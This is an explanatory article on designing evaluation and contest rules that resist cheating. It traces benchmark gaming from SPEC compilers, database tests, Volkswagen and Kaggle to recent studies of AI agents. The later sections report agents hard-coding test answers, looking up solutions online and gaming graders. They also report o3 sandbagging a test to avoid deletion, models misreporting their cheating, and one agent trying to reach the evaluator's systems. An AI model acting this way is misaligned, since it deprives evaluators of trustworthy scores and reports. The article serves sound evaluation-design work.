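# Writing evaluation and contest rules that hold against adversarial and AI-assisted competitors

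## What is an evaluation contest, and when has a competitor cheated?

An evaluation contest is any test with written rules and a score that competitors have a reason to influence. The most familiar kind in computing is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, usually with a leaderboard that ranks the results. Prize competitions also count, as do the safety evaluations that developers and governments run to find out whether an AI system could do serious harm. The organizers of a contest start with a question, such as which processor is fastest or whether a model can write working code, and turn it into tasks, a scoring method and rules. Competitors then try to improve their scores. If the score no longer reflects the answer to the original question, a competitor can do very well without anyone learning that answer.

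The *organiser* writes the rules, runs the test and settles disputes. The *entrant* is the person, team or company that submits an entry and is responsible for it. Often there is also an *agent*, an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The agent may be what is being tested, or it may be doing the work for an entrant. The software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory is called a *harness*, and it can determine the result. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one. An agent's score therefore partly reflects the work of whoever built the harness.

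### How an aim becomes a score

Suppose an organiser tests whether an agent can write correct programs by asking it for one that returns the number of days between two dates. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for catching coding agents that take shortcuts, uses a layout that fits this case. The agent works in a folder with four files: the problem statement, a template for the solution, a list of test cases (inputs with their expected outputs), and a script that runs the solution on those cases. Programmers call small automatic checks like these unit tests. The agent can read, edit and run all four files.

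An honest solution is code that accounts for month lengths and leap years. But if the file lists twenty pairs of dates, the agent can take a shortcut and write twenty lines of the form "if the dates are 1 January and 1 March 2023, return 59". The script will then report full marks, even though the program can't handle any pair outside the file.

Each step towards that result narrowed what was being tested. The organiser asked about programming in general, but the task covers one problem, and the *scorer* (the program, model or person that turns an entry into a score) checks twenty outputs for that problem. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes the same gap in tests of bug-fixing, where the evaluator wants the agent to fix the issue but the scorer checks that the code passes the unit tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) adds that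 user ratings are used to measure helpful conversation, and benchmark scores to measure competence.

More cases would help, but nobody can check every pair of dates. A *held-out test*, which entrants never see and which decides the final result, helps more. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's cases, up to ten, without telling the agents, and used them to look for shortcuts. A program that only lists the visible answers will probably fail the hidden cases. But three programs by Anthropic's Claude Code passed both the visible and hidden cases without solving the problem in general, because the cases happened to cover the possible inputs poorly.

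The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and the popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, which is about audits of British universities. In the example of the twenty dates, if a programmer who has never seen the dates writes a program that passes all twenty, it probably handles leap years correctly. Once the dates are visible and only passing counts, a program can pass all twenty without doing any arithmetic.

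The gap can also make an honest competitor fail. Anthropic describes a model that failed an evaluation as written although it had found the user a better solution. In *EvilGenie*, nine of the 154 problems were faulty because the scorer accepted only one of several valid outputs or the test cases contradicted the problem statement. At least one had an arbitrary expected output, so an agent had practically no way to pass except by hard-coding the answers or changing the tests. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on four of the nine faulty problems and on one of the other 145. Nine problems are a small sample, but the difference suggests that some apparent dishonesty results from organisers' mistakes.

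### Three definitions of cheating

Did the agent with its twenty lines cheat? Three organizations that run tests of this kind have published working definitions of cheating, and each definition reflects the tests it came from.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines cheating in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A model cheats when it steps outside the task's scope, or does something the rules expressly forbid, to reach a goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. The definition suits AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Because these tests require hacking, only a boundary can separate permitted attacks from cheating, such as attacking the machine that runs the test instead of the target machine. AISI's use of the label does not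 necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the organiser implemented it, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST's *Background*, a companion page from CAISI's parent agency, makes clear that cheating is not limited to breaking explicit rules. It judges cheating by the evaluator's intent and does not try to determine whether the model understood, or should have understood, what the task implied.

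In one of CAISI's cases, an agent had to exploit a known software flaw by sending a server a specially formatted request that would put it into an infinite loop. The scorer checked whether the server had stopped responding. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and it received the point. Hamin and Edelman call this *grader gaming* and distinguish it from *solution contamination*, where a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer.

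Terminal-Bench is a public benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. Companies submit their own agents to its leaderboard, so its organisers distinguish what a model does from what a submitter does. "Reward hacking" means that a model exploits a loophole to complete a task without demonstrating the capability the task was meant to measure. "Cheating" means that a submitter alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks.

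Suppose the date problem has only two rules: the program must pass the tests within ten minutes, and the agent may use the internet to install software. These rules apply to three acts as follows.

| Act | AISI | Hamin and Edelman | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the twenty expected answers into its program | Cheating, if outside the task's scope | Cheating (grader gaming) | Reward hacking |
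| The agent copies a published solution from the internet | Cheating, if outside the task's scope | Cheating (solution contamination) | Reward hacking |
| The entrant stores the answers in the harness before the run | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered | Cheating |

The conditions in AISI's column matter because these rules mention neither act. AISI would probably call both cheating, since it lists hard-coded answers and online searches for solutions among the behaviour that others have documented. An entrant could still argue that the internet was open. CAISI faced this problem on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software. It had left the internet on so that agents could install packages, and OpenAI's o3 used the connection to read a newer version of the library in which the bug was already fixed. This clearly counts as cheating under CAISI's definition,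 because a programmer fixing a bug for the first time has no later version to copy from.

The bottom row doesn't fit either government body's definition well, because both definitions concern what a model does. If the agent used the stored answers, CAISI's notion of solution contamination might cover it, but the model would then be blamed for something its maker had planted. The Terminal-Bench team has dealt with real cases. A company called OpenBlock hid encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. Another company, QuantFlow, uploaded each task's tests as part of its agent's set-up, which it said was an accident.

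A third case on the same list is hard to classify as either cheating or reward hacking. ForgeCode's agent begins by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it fetched the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. The organisers listed this as cheating but gave those runs a score of zero, which is their stated response to reward hacking. Their hesitation is understandable, because the note-taking step was part of the product ForgeCode submitted, but the model may have chosen what to fetch. Nobody can tell from the final score whether to hold ForgeCode or the model responsible.

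### Whether the score counts, and whether anyone did wrong

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question that CAISI sets aside. It defines cheating as trying to violate the expectations of honest work that an assignment creates, even if nobody has stated them. An interviewer, for example, can expect a candidate's own work without listing every prohibited act. Whether an act is cheating therefore depends on the assignment. Looking up an existing proof is sensible when a user simply wants the proof, but it is cheating when the user has set the problem as an interview. The paper also allows for ordinary curiosity. An agent that comes across a log file showing where a colleague's answers are has done nothing wrong until it opens those answers.

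This standard is closer to how people judge each other, and it explains why copying a published date function is acceptable at work but not in a test. Its weakness is that common sense doesn't settle intermediate cases. Gabor and colleagues found programs that solved small inputs by brute force and returned a fixed answer for all large ones. They classed this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, and conceded that such a program might be a fair best effort. They also saw Google's Gemini delete the test script after passing the tests. The solutions were correct, and Gemini probably deleted the script because training had taught it to clean up its own test files, even though the deletion looks like destroying evidence.

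CAISI's definition suits an organiser deciding whether to believe a score, while the standard in *CheatBench* suits one deciding whether an agent behaved acceptably. The answers can differ, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, where some agents behaved unacceptably by editing the tests but their scores were still sound because the scorer restores the original tests before grading. AISI and Phan and colleagues both count such failed attempts as cheating, whereas Hamin and Edelman write of a model "solving the task", which, read strictly, excludes them.

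A few narrower terms keep the two questions apart. A *loophole* is a gap in the rules or the scorer, such as the visible list of dates, that lets an entry score without the ability the test is meant to measure. An *exploit* is a particular use of a loophole, whether or not a written rule forbids it, and *reward hacking* is an AI model's use of an exploit to raise its score. A *breach* is an act that the written rules forbid. The twenty lines are an exploit from the start, and become a breach only when the organiser writes a rule against them. The word "cheating" is best used only to give a verdict, along with whose definition the verdict relies on.

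An entrant can break the rules without a clever exploit. Terminal-Bench (2025) requires all entrants to solve the same tasks under the same time limits, on the grounds that a leaderboard is useful only if it treats entries equally. OpenBlock changed the limits in one submission and said it did not know that this was cheating. When it resubmitted with the correct limits, its agent came top again. A time limit is a *bright-line rule*, meaning that anyone can tell whether an entrant broke it by checking a plain fact. A *purpose clause* states what the test is for and forbids acts that defeat that aim, even if no other rule names them. It would immediately rule out the twenty lines, but somebody has to judge what defeats the aim. The main evidence is usually the *transcript*, the record of the agent's messages, actions and any visible reasoning.

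### When the competitor wants a low score

A safety evaluation is a contest because its result has consequences, even though there is no prize and often no rival entrant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks that tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds, and evaluations inform those thresholds, as O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*. A developer whose model crosses a threshold may face delay and expensive precautions, so developers have a stake in the result. Some models have also behaved as if they had a stake in it.

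Whether a competitor gains from a high or a low score depends on the test. On a public coding benchmark, everyone wants to score high. On a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, a high score can bring restrictions, so competitors gain by doing badly. O'Brien separates both from tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives its users or resists shutdown, where competitors gain by making the model appear safe.

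Deliberate underperformance is called *sandbagging*. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of such behaviour, lists correct reasoning followed by a deliberately wrong answer as one sign of it. o3 did something similar in 2025, when OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research gave it a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then gave answers that earned a failing score, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5, by contrast, still answered correctly when Apollo led it to believe that high scores might block its release. But in 52% of those samples Apollo also found signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, which makes the good behaviour hard to interpret.

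Inflated scores remain a problem in safety work too. The evaluator METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a human about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers disallowed successes that came from reward hacking.

The three definitions of cheating were written for that second problem and fit the first one poorly, because each describes a competitor who reaches a goal or completes a task by improper means. Suppose the agent with the date problem writes a correct program and then changes one line so that leap years come out wrong. The result looks like an ordinary bug to the scorer. The agent has taken no shortcut, and it has broken no rule unless the rules require its best effort.

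## How did people and companies get around test rules before AI agents?

Companies exploited the gap between a test and its purpose long before anyone tested an AI agent, and processor makers left an unusually full record of it. In the 1980s, each maker largely chose how to test its own machines. *A Retrospective Look at SPEC Benchmarking* (Henning, 2022) describes a vendor's 1985 performance guide in which two benchmark programs took no time at all. A compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) can delete calculations whose results are never used, which apparently left nothing to run in those two programs.

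Workstation makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) to replace such figures with comparable ones. SPEC released its first set of processor benchmarks in 1989. Competing companies write the tests together, and the committee for the latest set includes AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia, according to SPEC (2026).

SPEC distributes its benchmarks as source code. Entrants may change almost none of that code, but they bring their own compiler, the program that translates the code into a form a computer can run, and choose its settings. A good compiler finds ways to produce the same output with less work. Customers benefit from this optimization, but letting entrants supply the compiler also lets them change how the test runs without editing its code.

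Each program's score is a reference machine's running time divided by the tested machine's. SPEC combines these ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* ratios together and takes the *n*th root. If an entrant makes only one program *f* times faster, the overall score rises by a factor of *f* to the power 1/*n*. In a set of ten programs, making one nine times faster raises the overall score by about 25%.

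### matrix300

The rules for SPEC's early benchmarks banned software "designed specifically for any of the SPEC benchmark releases", as quoted in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* (Weicker, 1995). Weicker represented Siemens Nixdorf at SPEC and was vice chairman of the steering committee responsible. Applying the rule depended on knowing what a piece of software was designed for, and a program in the 1989 set made this very hard to determine.

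The program, matrix300, multiplied 300-by-300 tables of numbers, which takes 27 million multiplications per product. A processor does the arithmetic quickly, but fetching the numbers is slow unless they are in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A straightforward program works along a row of one table and down a column of the other. By the time the program needs a number again, later numbers have replaced it in the cache, and the processor has to wait for main memory.

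Compiler writers dealt with this with a technique called blocking. The compiler reorders the loops so that the program works on square pieces of the tables, each small enough to stay in the cache, and finishes one piece before fetching the next. The program can then use each number it fetches from main memory in many multiplications. If the pieces are *b* numbers wide, the program accesses main memory roughly *b* times less often.

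*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, reports that an improved compiler for IBM's Powerstation 550 workstation made one benchmark, matrix300, more than nine times faster but had essentially no effect on eight of the other nine. The machine ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the reference computer did, compared with 30 to 140 times as fast for the other programs. A buyer who expected the higher figure in daily use would have been badly disappointed.

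The odd scores appeared in SPEC's own reports in late 1991, so nobody had to investigate. SPEC had chosen matrix300 to load the memory system, but blocking removed most of that load. SPEC left the program out of its 1992 set.

Several companies had bought or developed compiler technology with this benchmark in mind, which looks like cheating under the rule that Weicker quotes. But matrix multiplication is common in scientific computing, and blocking speeds it up for everyone. *gcc as benchmark?* (Mashey, 1995), a collection of internet posts by one of SPEC's founders, treats matrix300 as a case of fundamentally better compilers that happened to destroy a test. I think that's right about the compilers, though it doesn't help the buyer.

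### eqntott and Intel's apology

The 1992 set kept another program with the same weakness. According to Weicker, eqntott spent about four fifths of its time in one short routine that compared two lists of numbers. Each entry was 0, 1 or 2, and the routine treated 2 as 0 and stopped at the first difference. Given the lists 0, 2, 1, 1 and 2, 0, 1, 0, it would stop at the fourth entry. SPEC knew how much time the program spent in this routine when it kept the program, but didn't expect anyone to find an optimization that would trivialize it.

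Compiler writers found several shortcuts. Some compilers added a check that skipped ahead whenever two entries were already equal, since equal entries stay equal after the 2s become 0s. Others produced code that loaded two or four entries at once, since each entry took up only 16 bits and processors of the time could load 32 or 64 bits together.

Weicker considers the wider loads legitimate if the compiler implements them properly. They work for any program with data of this kind, but few programs have such data, so eqntott gained far more than most. To tell a legitimate optimization from a rigged one, he proposes checking that it produces correct code for every program and that it also speeds up programs similar but not identical to the benchmark. An investigator can write a near-copy of the benchmark and see whether it runs faster too. A high score or suspiciously neat machine code is only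 a hint of rigging, because honest work can produce both.

Intel's compiler produced incorrect code for eqntott, a SPEC benchmark, but still passed SPEC's check of the output. *Intel Rolls Out Pentiums at 150, 166 MHz*, a January 1996 news round-up in Microprocessor Report, explains that Intel had modified the compiler to look for sequences peculiar to eqntott and replace them with hand-written machine code. The replacement left out operations that the program needed. It gave the right answer on SPEC's input but could have given wrong answers on other data.

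Motorola, a competitor, grew suspicious of the eqntott score and investigated. Intel handed over its compiled programs, and Motorola found the faulty routine. On 5 January 1996 Intel (1996) announced that it had overstated its results on SPECint92, the integer half of the 1992 set, by about 10% for certain processors. It blamed a bug in a test version of the compiler, apologized and promised corrected figures within ten days. The size of the error fits the scoring formula, which averaged six programs, so doubling the speed of one raised the total by about 12%.

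Intel apologized for the bug but not for targeting the benchmark. It said it had included some of the eqntott optimizations to allow a fair comparison with other vendors who were using the same ones. Microprocessor Report called benchmark-specific optimization widespread and legal under SPEC's rules, which is hard to reconcile with the ban that Weicker quotes. Most likely, SPEC had the ban in its written rules but didn't enforce it, since Weicker reports that SPEC's members disagreed about whether SPEC should rule on particular optimizations at all.

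By then, SPEC had already rewritten its rules. For its 1995 benchmarks, SPEC (1995) expected an optimization to produce correct code and improve performance for a class of programs larger than any one SPEC benchmark or set of benchmarks. SPEC now judged an optimization by its effect on other programs instead of by what the compiler writer had intended. It could ask a vendor to withdraw an offending optimization or make it more general, and it could also remove a compromised benchmark. The new set no longer included eqntott.

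Vendors had been choosing long lists of compiler settings separately for each program, so in the same rules SPEC also required a "baseline" result, in which all programs in the same language used the same settings, with at most four optimization options. This was a much blunter measure, and anyone could check the limit by counting the options. The limit of four didn't last (a 2023 result lists at least seven such options for C programs), but baseline results still require common settings.

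### The 2024 ruling on Intel's compiler

By the time of the CPU 2017 benchmarks, the wide-applicability test had become rule 1.4. SPEC (2020) treats a published result as a claim that the methods behind it help a class of programs larger than the benchmarks, and the tester must be able to make a credible public case that real applications may benefit. SPEC admits in the same rule that it is sometimes hard to tell a legitimate optimization from a targeted one. It has no independent auditor and assumes testers are honest, though it encourages members to review each other's results.

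The benchmark in dispute this time was xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of Intel's compiler contained an optimization aimed at it. According to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, the news site Phoronix estimated that the optimization raised the overall integer score by up to 9% for speed and about 4% for throughput. Each score combines ten programs, so gains of that size would mean that xalancbmk itself ran more than twice as fast in the speed test and about one and a half times as fast in the throughput test.

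A gain of that size was easy to miss. SPEC (2023) published a result in February of that year for a server made by the Chinese company xFusion. In it, xalancbmk scores 1,800, another program also scores 1,800, and a third scores 2,080, so no score stands out the way matrix300's did.

How SPEC found the optimization is less clear than in the earlier Intel case. Morphy's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit. In *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, ServeTheHome notes that a later compiler version had already dropped the optimization, and suspects that SPEC and Intel had dealt with the matter privately some time before.

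The same article compares a marked result for one Intel server chip with an unmarked result for its successor, which has nearly identical cores and runs at higher clock speeds. The newer chip is faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. The servers and compiler versions also differ, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the optimization very likely contributed to the older chip's lead on xalancbmk.

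In early 2024 SPEC added a note to the affected results, ruling that the compiler had specifically improved xalancbmk "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", through a transformation with "narrow applicability". To encourage optimizations that apply widely, SPEC said it would "no longer publish results using this optimization". The marked results remain in the database "for historical reference".

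The count of affected results comes from the press and rose as reporters searched. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported more than 2,000, and later reports settled on more than 2,600. Henning counted 28,357 published CPU 2017 results in August 2022, so SPEC marked fewer than one in ten results.

Headlines called the results invalid, and Morphy wrote that Intel had cheated. SPEC used neither word in its note and didn't accuse Intel by name, partly because the entrants were server makers such as xFusion, Dell and HPE. They had used a compiler that Intel supplied and may not have known what it did to xalancbmk. Intel told TechRadar that it respected SPEC's decision.

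Leaving the results up preserved the evidence and kept years of comparisons intact. But the xFusion page still shows its overall score of 997 near the top, and the note comes further down, after the descriptions of the hardware and software. A buyer who copies the score into a spreadsheet will probably never see the note.

SPEC has since defined more exactly what it bans. The rules for CPU 2026, released in May 2026, prohibit any "benchmark special", meaning a method so narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark that it doesn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. The evidence SPEC counts against a method includes a compiler that recognizes a benchmark by name, contains pieces of its source code, or uses information its makers could only have got from the benchmark. The last of these closely matches the wording of the 2024 note.

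A vendor can defend a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independent, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%. The vendor runs the code ten times with the method and ten times without it, then compares the medians. If both sides' evidence succeeds, or neither side's does, the committee considers more subjective signs, such as whether the method's preconditions are too specific to occur in ordinary programs.

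Both sides can measure whether an optimization meets the threshold, but the threshold is low. An optimization that doubles the speed of a benchmark and speeds up one other program by 2% would meet it. Such an optimization might be legitimate and still produce a score of little use to buyers, which was the problem with matrix300. When that happens, SPEC still has to replace the benchmark.

### Database benchmarks and the "benchmark special"

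The phrase "benchmark special" was already more than thirty years old in database testing. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), another consortium of competing vendors, publishes tests of how many transactions a database system can handle. Its early benchmark TPC-A imitated bank tellers recording deposits and withdrawals. The specification detailed what a transaction had to do and how reliably the system had to store it, but did not ban features built for the test.

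Oracle's database had an option called discrete transactions, which saved work on short, simple transactions by holding back all changes until the end. Its restrictions made it awkward for many ordinary applications. In 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding the option to inflate its results on the TPC-A benchmark. Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, and it had a good case under the wording at the time.

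The TPC closed the gap later that year with a general ban on implementations that improve benchmark results without improving real-world performance or pricing. It also listed questions for judging a suspect feature: whether the vendor documents and supports it, whether customers use it, and whether it takes advantage of the limited nature of the benchmark. Much like SPEC's rules, these questions concern the feature's use outside the test, and an outsider can answer most of them without knowing why an engineer wrote the code.

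### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car makers had faced a rule of this kind for decades. US regulations ban "defeat devices", which they define as design elements that make emission controls less effective under conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. Exceptions include measures needed to protect the vehicle from damage or accident, and conditions that the official test substantially covers. The definition doesn't require the device to recognize the test, and a regulator doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

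Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests. In these tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds. The software recognized them from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The car ran its emission controls fully during a test but switched to another setting on the road, where its nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

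Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by testing diesel cars with portable equipment on American roads instead of in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the tests. The researchers' 2014 report found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but the recall barely helped. It admitted using the software only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

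On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued Volkswagen a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, on top of a settlement with owners and regulators worth up to $14.7 billion.

The existing ban on defeat devices was adequate, but the emissions test had to change. From September 2017 the European Union required new car models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Officials had started work on the road test before the scandal because they knew that laboratory tests understated emissions from diesel cars. Road results vary with traffic and weather, so the EU at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides and later tightened the allowance. It accepted a less precise measurement in exchange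 for a test that a car's software would have more trouble detecting.

People can still argue about the exceptions to a rule, even when it defines what is banned by its effects. Several European car makers reduced emission controls outside a certain temperature range and argued that this protected the engine. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that preventing wear or clogging did not justify such software, and that the risk had to be one of sudden and exceptional damage.

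### PetFinder's hidden answers

Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, ran a contest in early 2019 for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian animal-adoption site. Competitors had to predict how quickly each animal would find a home. To guard against leaked answers, Kaggle had them submit code, which it ran on its own computers against test data they couldn't see, but it allowed them to bring in outside data.

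The winning team, Bestpetting, used that permission to bring in the answers. The animals in the test had been listed on PetFinder.my's public website, so the team could collect their adoption records there. It hid these records in an external dataset that looked harmless. The submitted code matched animals in the hidden test to this dataset and recovered the answers, but used them for only about one animal in ten, which kept the score from looking impossible.

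Nobody noticed the trick for months. Benjamin Minixhofer, another competitor, found it while helping PetFinder.my put the winning entries to use, and he made it public in January 2020. Kaggle disqualified the team, took back the $10,000 first prize and permanently banned the team's best-known member. His employer, the software company H2O.ai, also dismissed him. The case was fairly clear under the existing rules. The mistake was to assume that a test set is secret because the organiser doesn't hand it out.

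### Recognition, tuning and smuggled answers

Compilers were cheating on tests before Volkswagen's cars did. Mashey describes one that searched its input for "DONGARRA", the surname of an author of the Linpack benchmark. If it found the name, it treated the input as Linpack and produced perfect code for it. Cheats of this kind stop working when they can't recognize the test, so an organiser can rename the variables, write a near-copy of the benchmark or drive the car on a road.

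Tuning to one item is harder to expose, because it may not involve anything false. Mashey's example is a compiler for Intel's i860 processor that scored 30 to 40% higher than expected on Dhrystone, a small benchmark from the 1980s. Dhrystone spent much of its time copying a piece of text 30 characters long. The compiler padded the text to 32 characters and copied it with four instructions. This method is correct and would work in any program with a fixed text of suitable length, but such programs are rare. Disguising the benchmark wouldn't necessarily reveal the tuning. The organiser has to check how much other programs gain, or stop using the item.

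Mashey conceded that the line between general optimizations and ones aimed at a benchmark isn't sharp when another engineer challenged him about eqntott. Loading several small numbers at once is a general technique, and if a compiler applied it everywhere, the higher score would be fair. But general versions were hard to write, so compilers tended to look for code that closely matched eqntott and apply the technique only there.

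Someone has to read an entry to catch smuggled answers. The PetFinder code would have passed a disguise test as long as the animals were still recognizable, and arguing about wide applicability would not have helped. The same is true of the encrypted solutions that OpenBlock hid inside its Terminal-Bench agent. A held-out test protects against neither if the answers are available elsewhere. Baidu's excess submissions to the ImageNet contest in 2015 were different, because extra attempts can raise a score without any hidden answers in the entry.

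In most of these cases, people discovered the workaround because they had access to more than the score. Motorola had Intel's compiled programs, the researchers in West Virginia had cars they could drive wherever they liked, and Minixhofer had the winning team's code.

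## How often do AI agents break evaluation rules, and does forbidding it help?

An organiser who tests an AI agent can keep its transcript, which records every command the agent gave, and use it to count exploits, including failed ones. Several groups have published such counts since late 2025, with figures ranging from well under 1% of attempts to more than 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the groups counted, which tools the agents had and what instructions they were given.

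### Five models on AISI's hacking tests

In July 2026 AISI reported how often five models cheated on its cybersecurity tests, which involve finding a hidden string. Each model made 475 test runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The shares of runs with a cheating attempt come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

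| Model | Developer | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance can move a rate of this size by about three percentage points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. Every task had rules and nobody had asked the models to cheat, so these rates measure how often the models broke rules.

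Among the five models AISI tested, from two companies, the more capable ones did not cheat more often. AISI concludes that the rate of cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. The sample is thin evidence for that, but *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) also found no relationship between ability and cheating across 22 models. However, when Phan and colleagues gave older and newer models the same tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, the older ones cheated less. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the opportunities and took fewer of those they found. Skill probably helps a model find a loophole, while training has more influence on whether it uses one.

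A model's rule-breaking rate on one test poorly predicts its rate on another. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second among AISI's five models, but METR (2026) detected more cheating from it than from any other public model METR had run on the same harness.

AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to check the transcripts may have missed some cases. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then tested it against cheating that people had already identified. The rates are lower bounds only if the monitor rarely flags honest runs as cheating. For the capability results it publishes, AISI also has people read the transcripts, and it knows of no success achieved by cheating that remained in those results.

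Asking the models was much less reliable. When AISI asked them afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they didn't consistently mention the cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some described the act accurately but said it was allowed. Their visible reasoning was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorized act in 40% of its cases.

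In the most alarming case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it. The model under test kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, though AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

### Why CAISI counted so few cases

CAISI had published much lower counts in late 2025, after searching the logs of its earlier evaluations. It found three cases in which GPT-5 succeeded by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 did, on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions in which the competitor also looks for a hidden string. On SWE-bench Verified, each model had one attempt at each of 498 bugs. o3 succeeded twice by reading a newer version of the code, and o4-mini passed the tests for five bugs without properly fixing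 them.

CAISI counted only successes, each confirmed by people, while AISI's rates include failed attempts. CAISI saw many more failed attempts than successes. It searched the Cybench logs of 14 models for guesses and found that every model had tried at least once to guess the hidden string without solving the task. None of the guesses were right.

Three audits of Cybench reported very different cheating rates, depending on how they counted. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode report that CAISI found cheating in about 0.3% of logs, and that Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. In the Kouremetis group's own test, which gave agents no instruction against cheating, they cheated in 37.1% of successful runs.

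Part of the difference comes from how each group defines cheating. The Dreadnode team counted a run as cheated if the agent searched for a published solution, even if the search returned nothing useful. Stein, Brown and colleagues required evidence that the agent had obtained one. The definitions can't be ranked from narrowest to broadest, because CAISI lists guessing among the unsuccessful ways to cheat, while the Dreadnode team doesn't count it.

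Internet access matters at least as much, because competitors have published walkthroughs of many Cybench tasks. CAISI's agents could reach the walkthroughs only through general programming tools, whereas Dreadnode's agents had tools for searching the web and reading pages. Of the 167 runs in which Dreadnode's agents cheated without a warning, 161 involved web search. NIST recounts that the evaluation company Scale AI also caught models looking up answers to benchmarks other than hacking puzzles, and that performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

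The rate also depends on the task. On one Cybench puzzle, 82% of Dreadnode's unwarned agents tried to cheat, and on another none did. For five of the 23 puzzles, every unwarned success involved cheating. Agents generally seem to cheat more when honest work is hard. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in word and logic games and made the games harder in steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses. Most models exploited the loopholes more often at each step.

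### What a warning changed at Dreadnode

Dreadnode's study is the largest of these tests of whether telling an agent not to cheat makes a difference. Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models from seven developers the same 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. The second included a standard warning to solve the task legitimately, without searching online for the solution or looking for it in the test system's files or settings. The third included a severe warning, which also stated that the test was monitored, gave a numbered list of four kinds of prohibited acts, and threatened automatic failure even for a correct answer.

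An AI judge read all 1,518 transcripts, a program searched them for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The team excluded one model's runs under the standard warning because the model had mostly stopped without attempting the tasks. In the remaining 1,495 runs, agents tried to cheat 33.0% of the time with no warning, 18.6% with the standard warning and 8.5% with the severe one.

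The first figure counts exploits rather than rule breaches, because agents that got no warning had a search tool and no rule against using it to find a solution. The 18.6% is a better comparison with AISI's results, because AISI's tasks also had rules. It is still higher than any of AISI's five rates, which is unsurprising for a public benchmark with published solutions.

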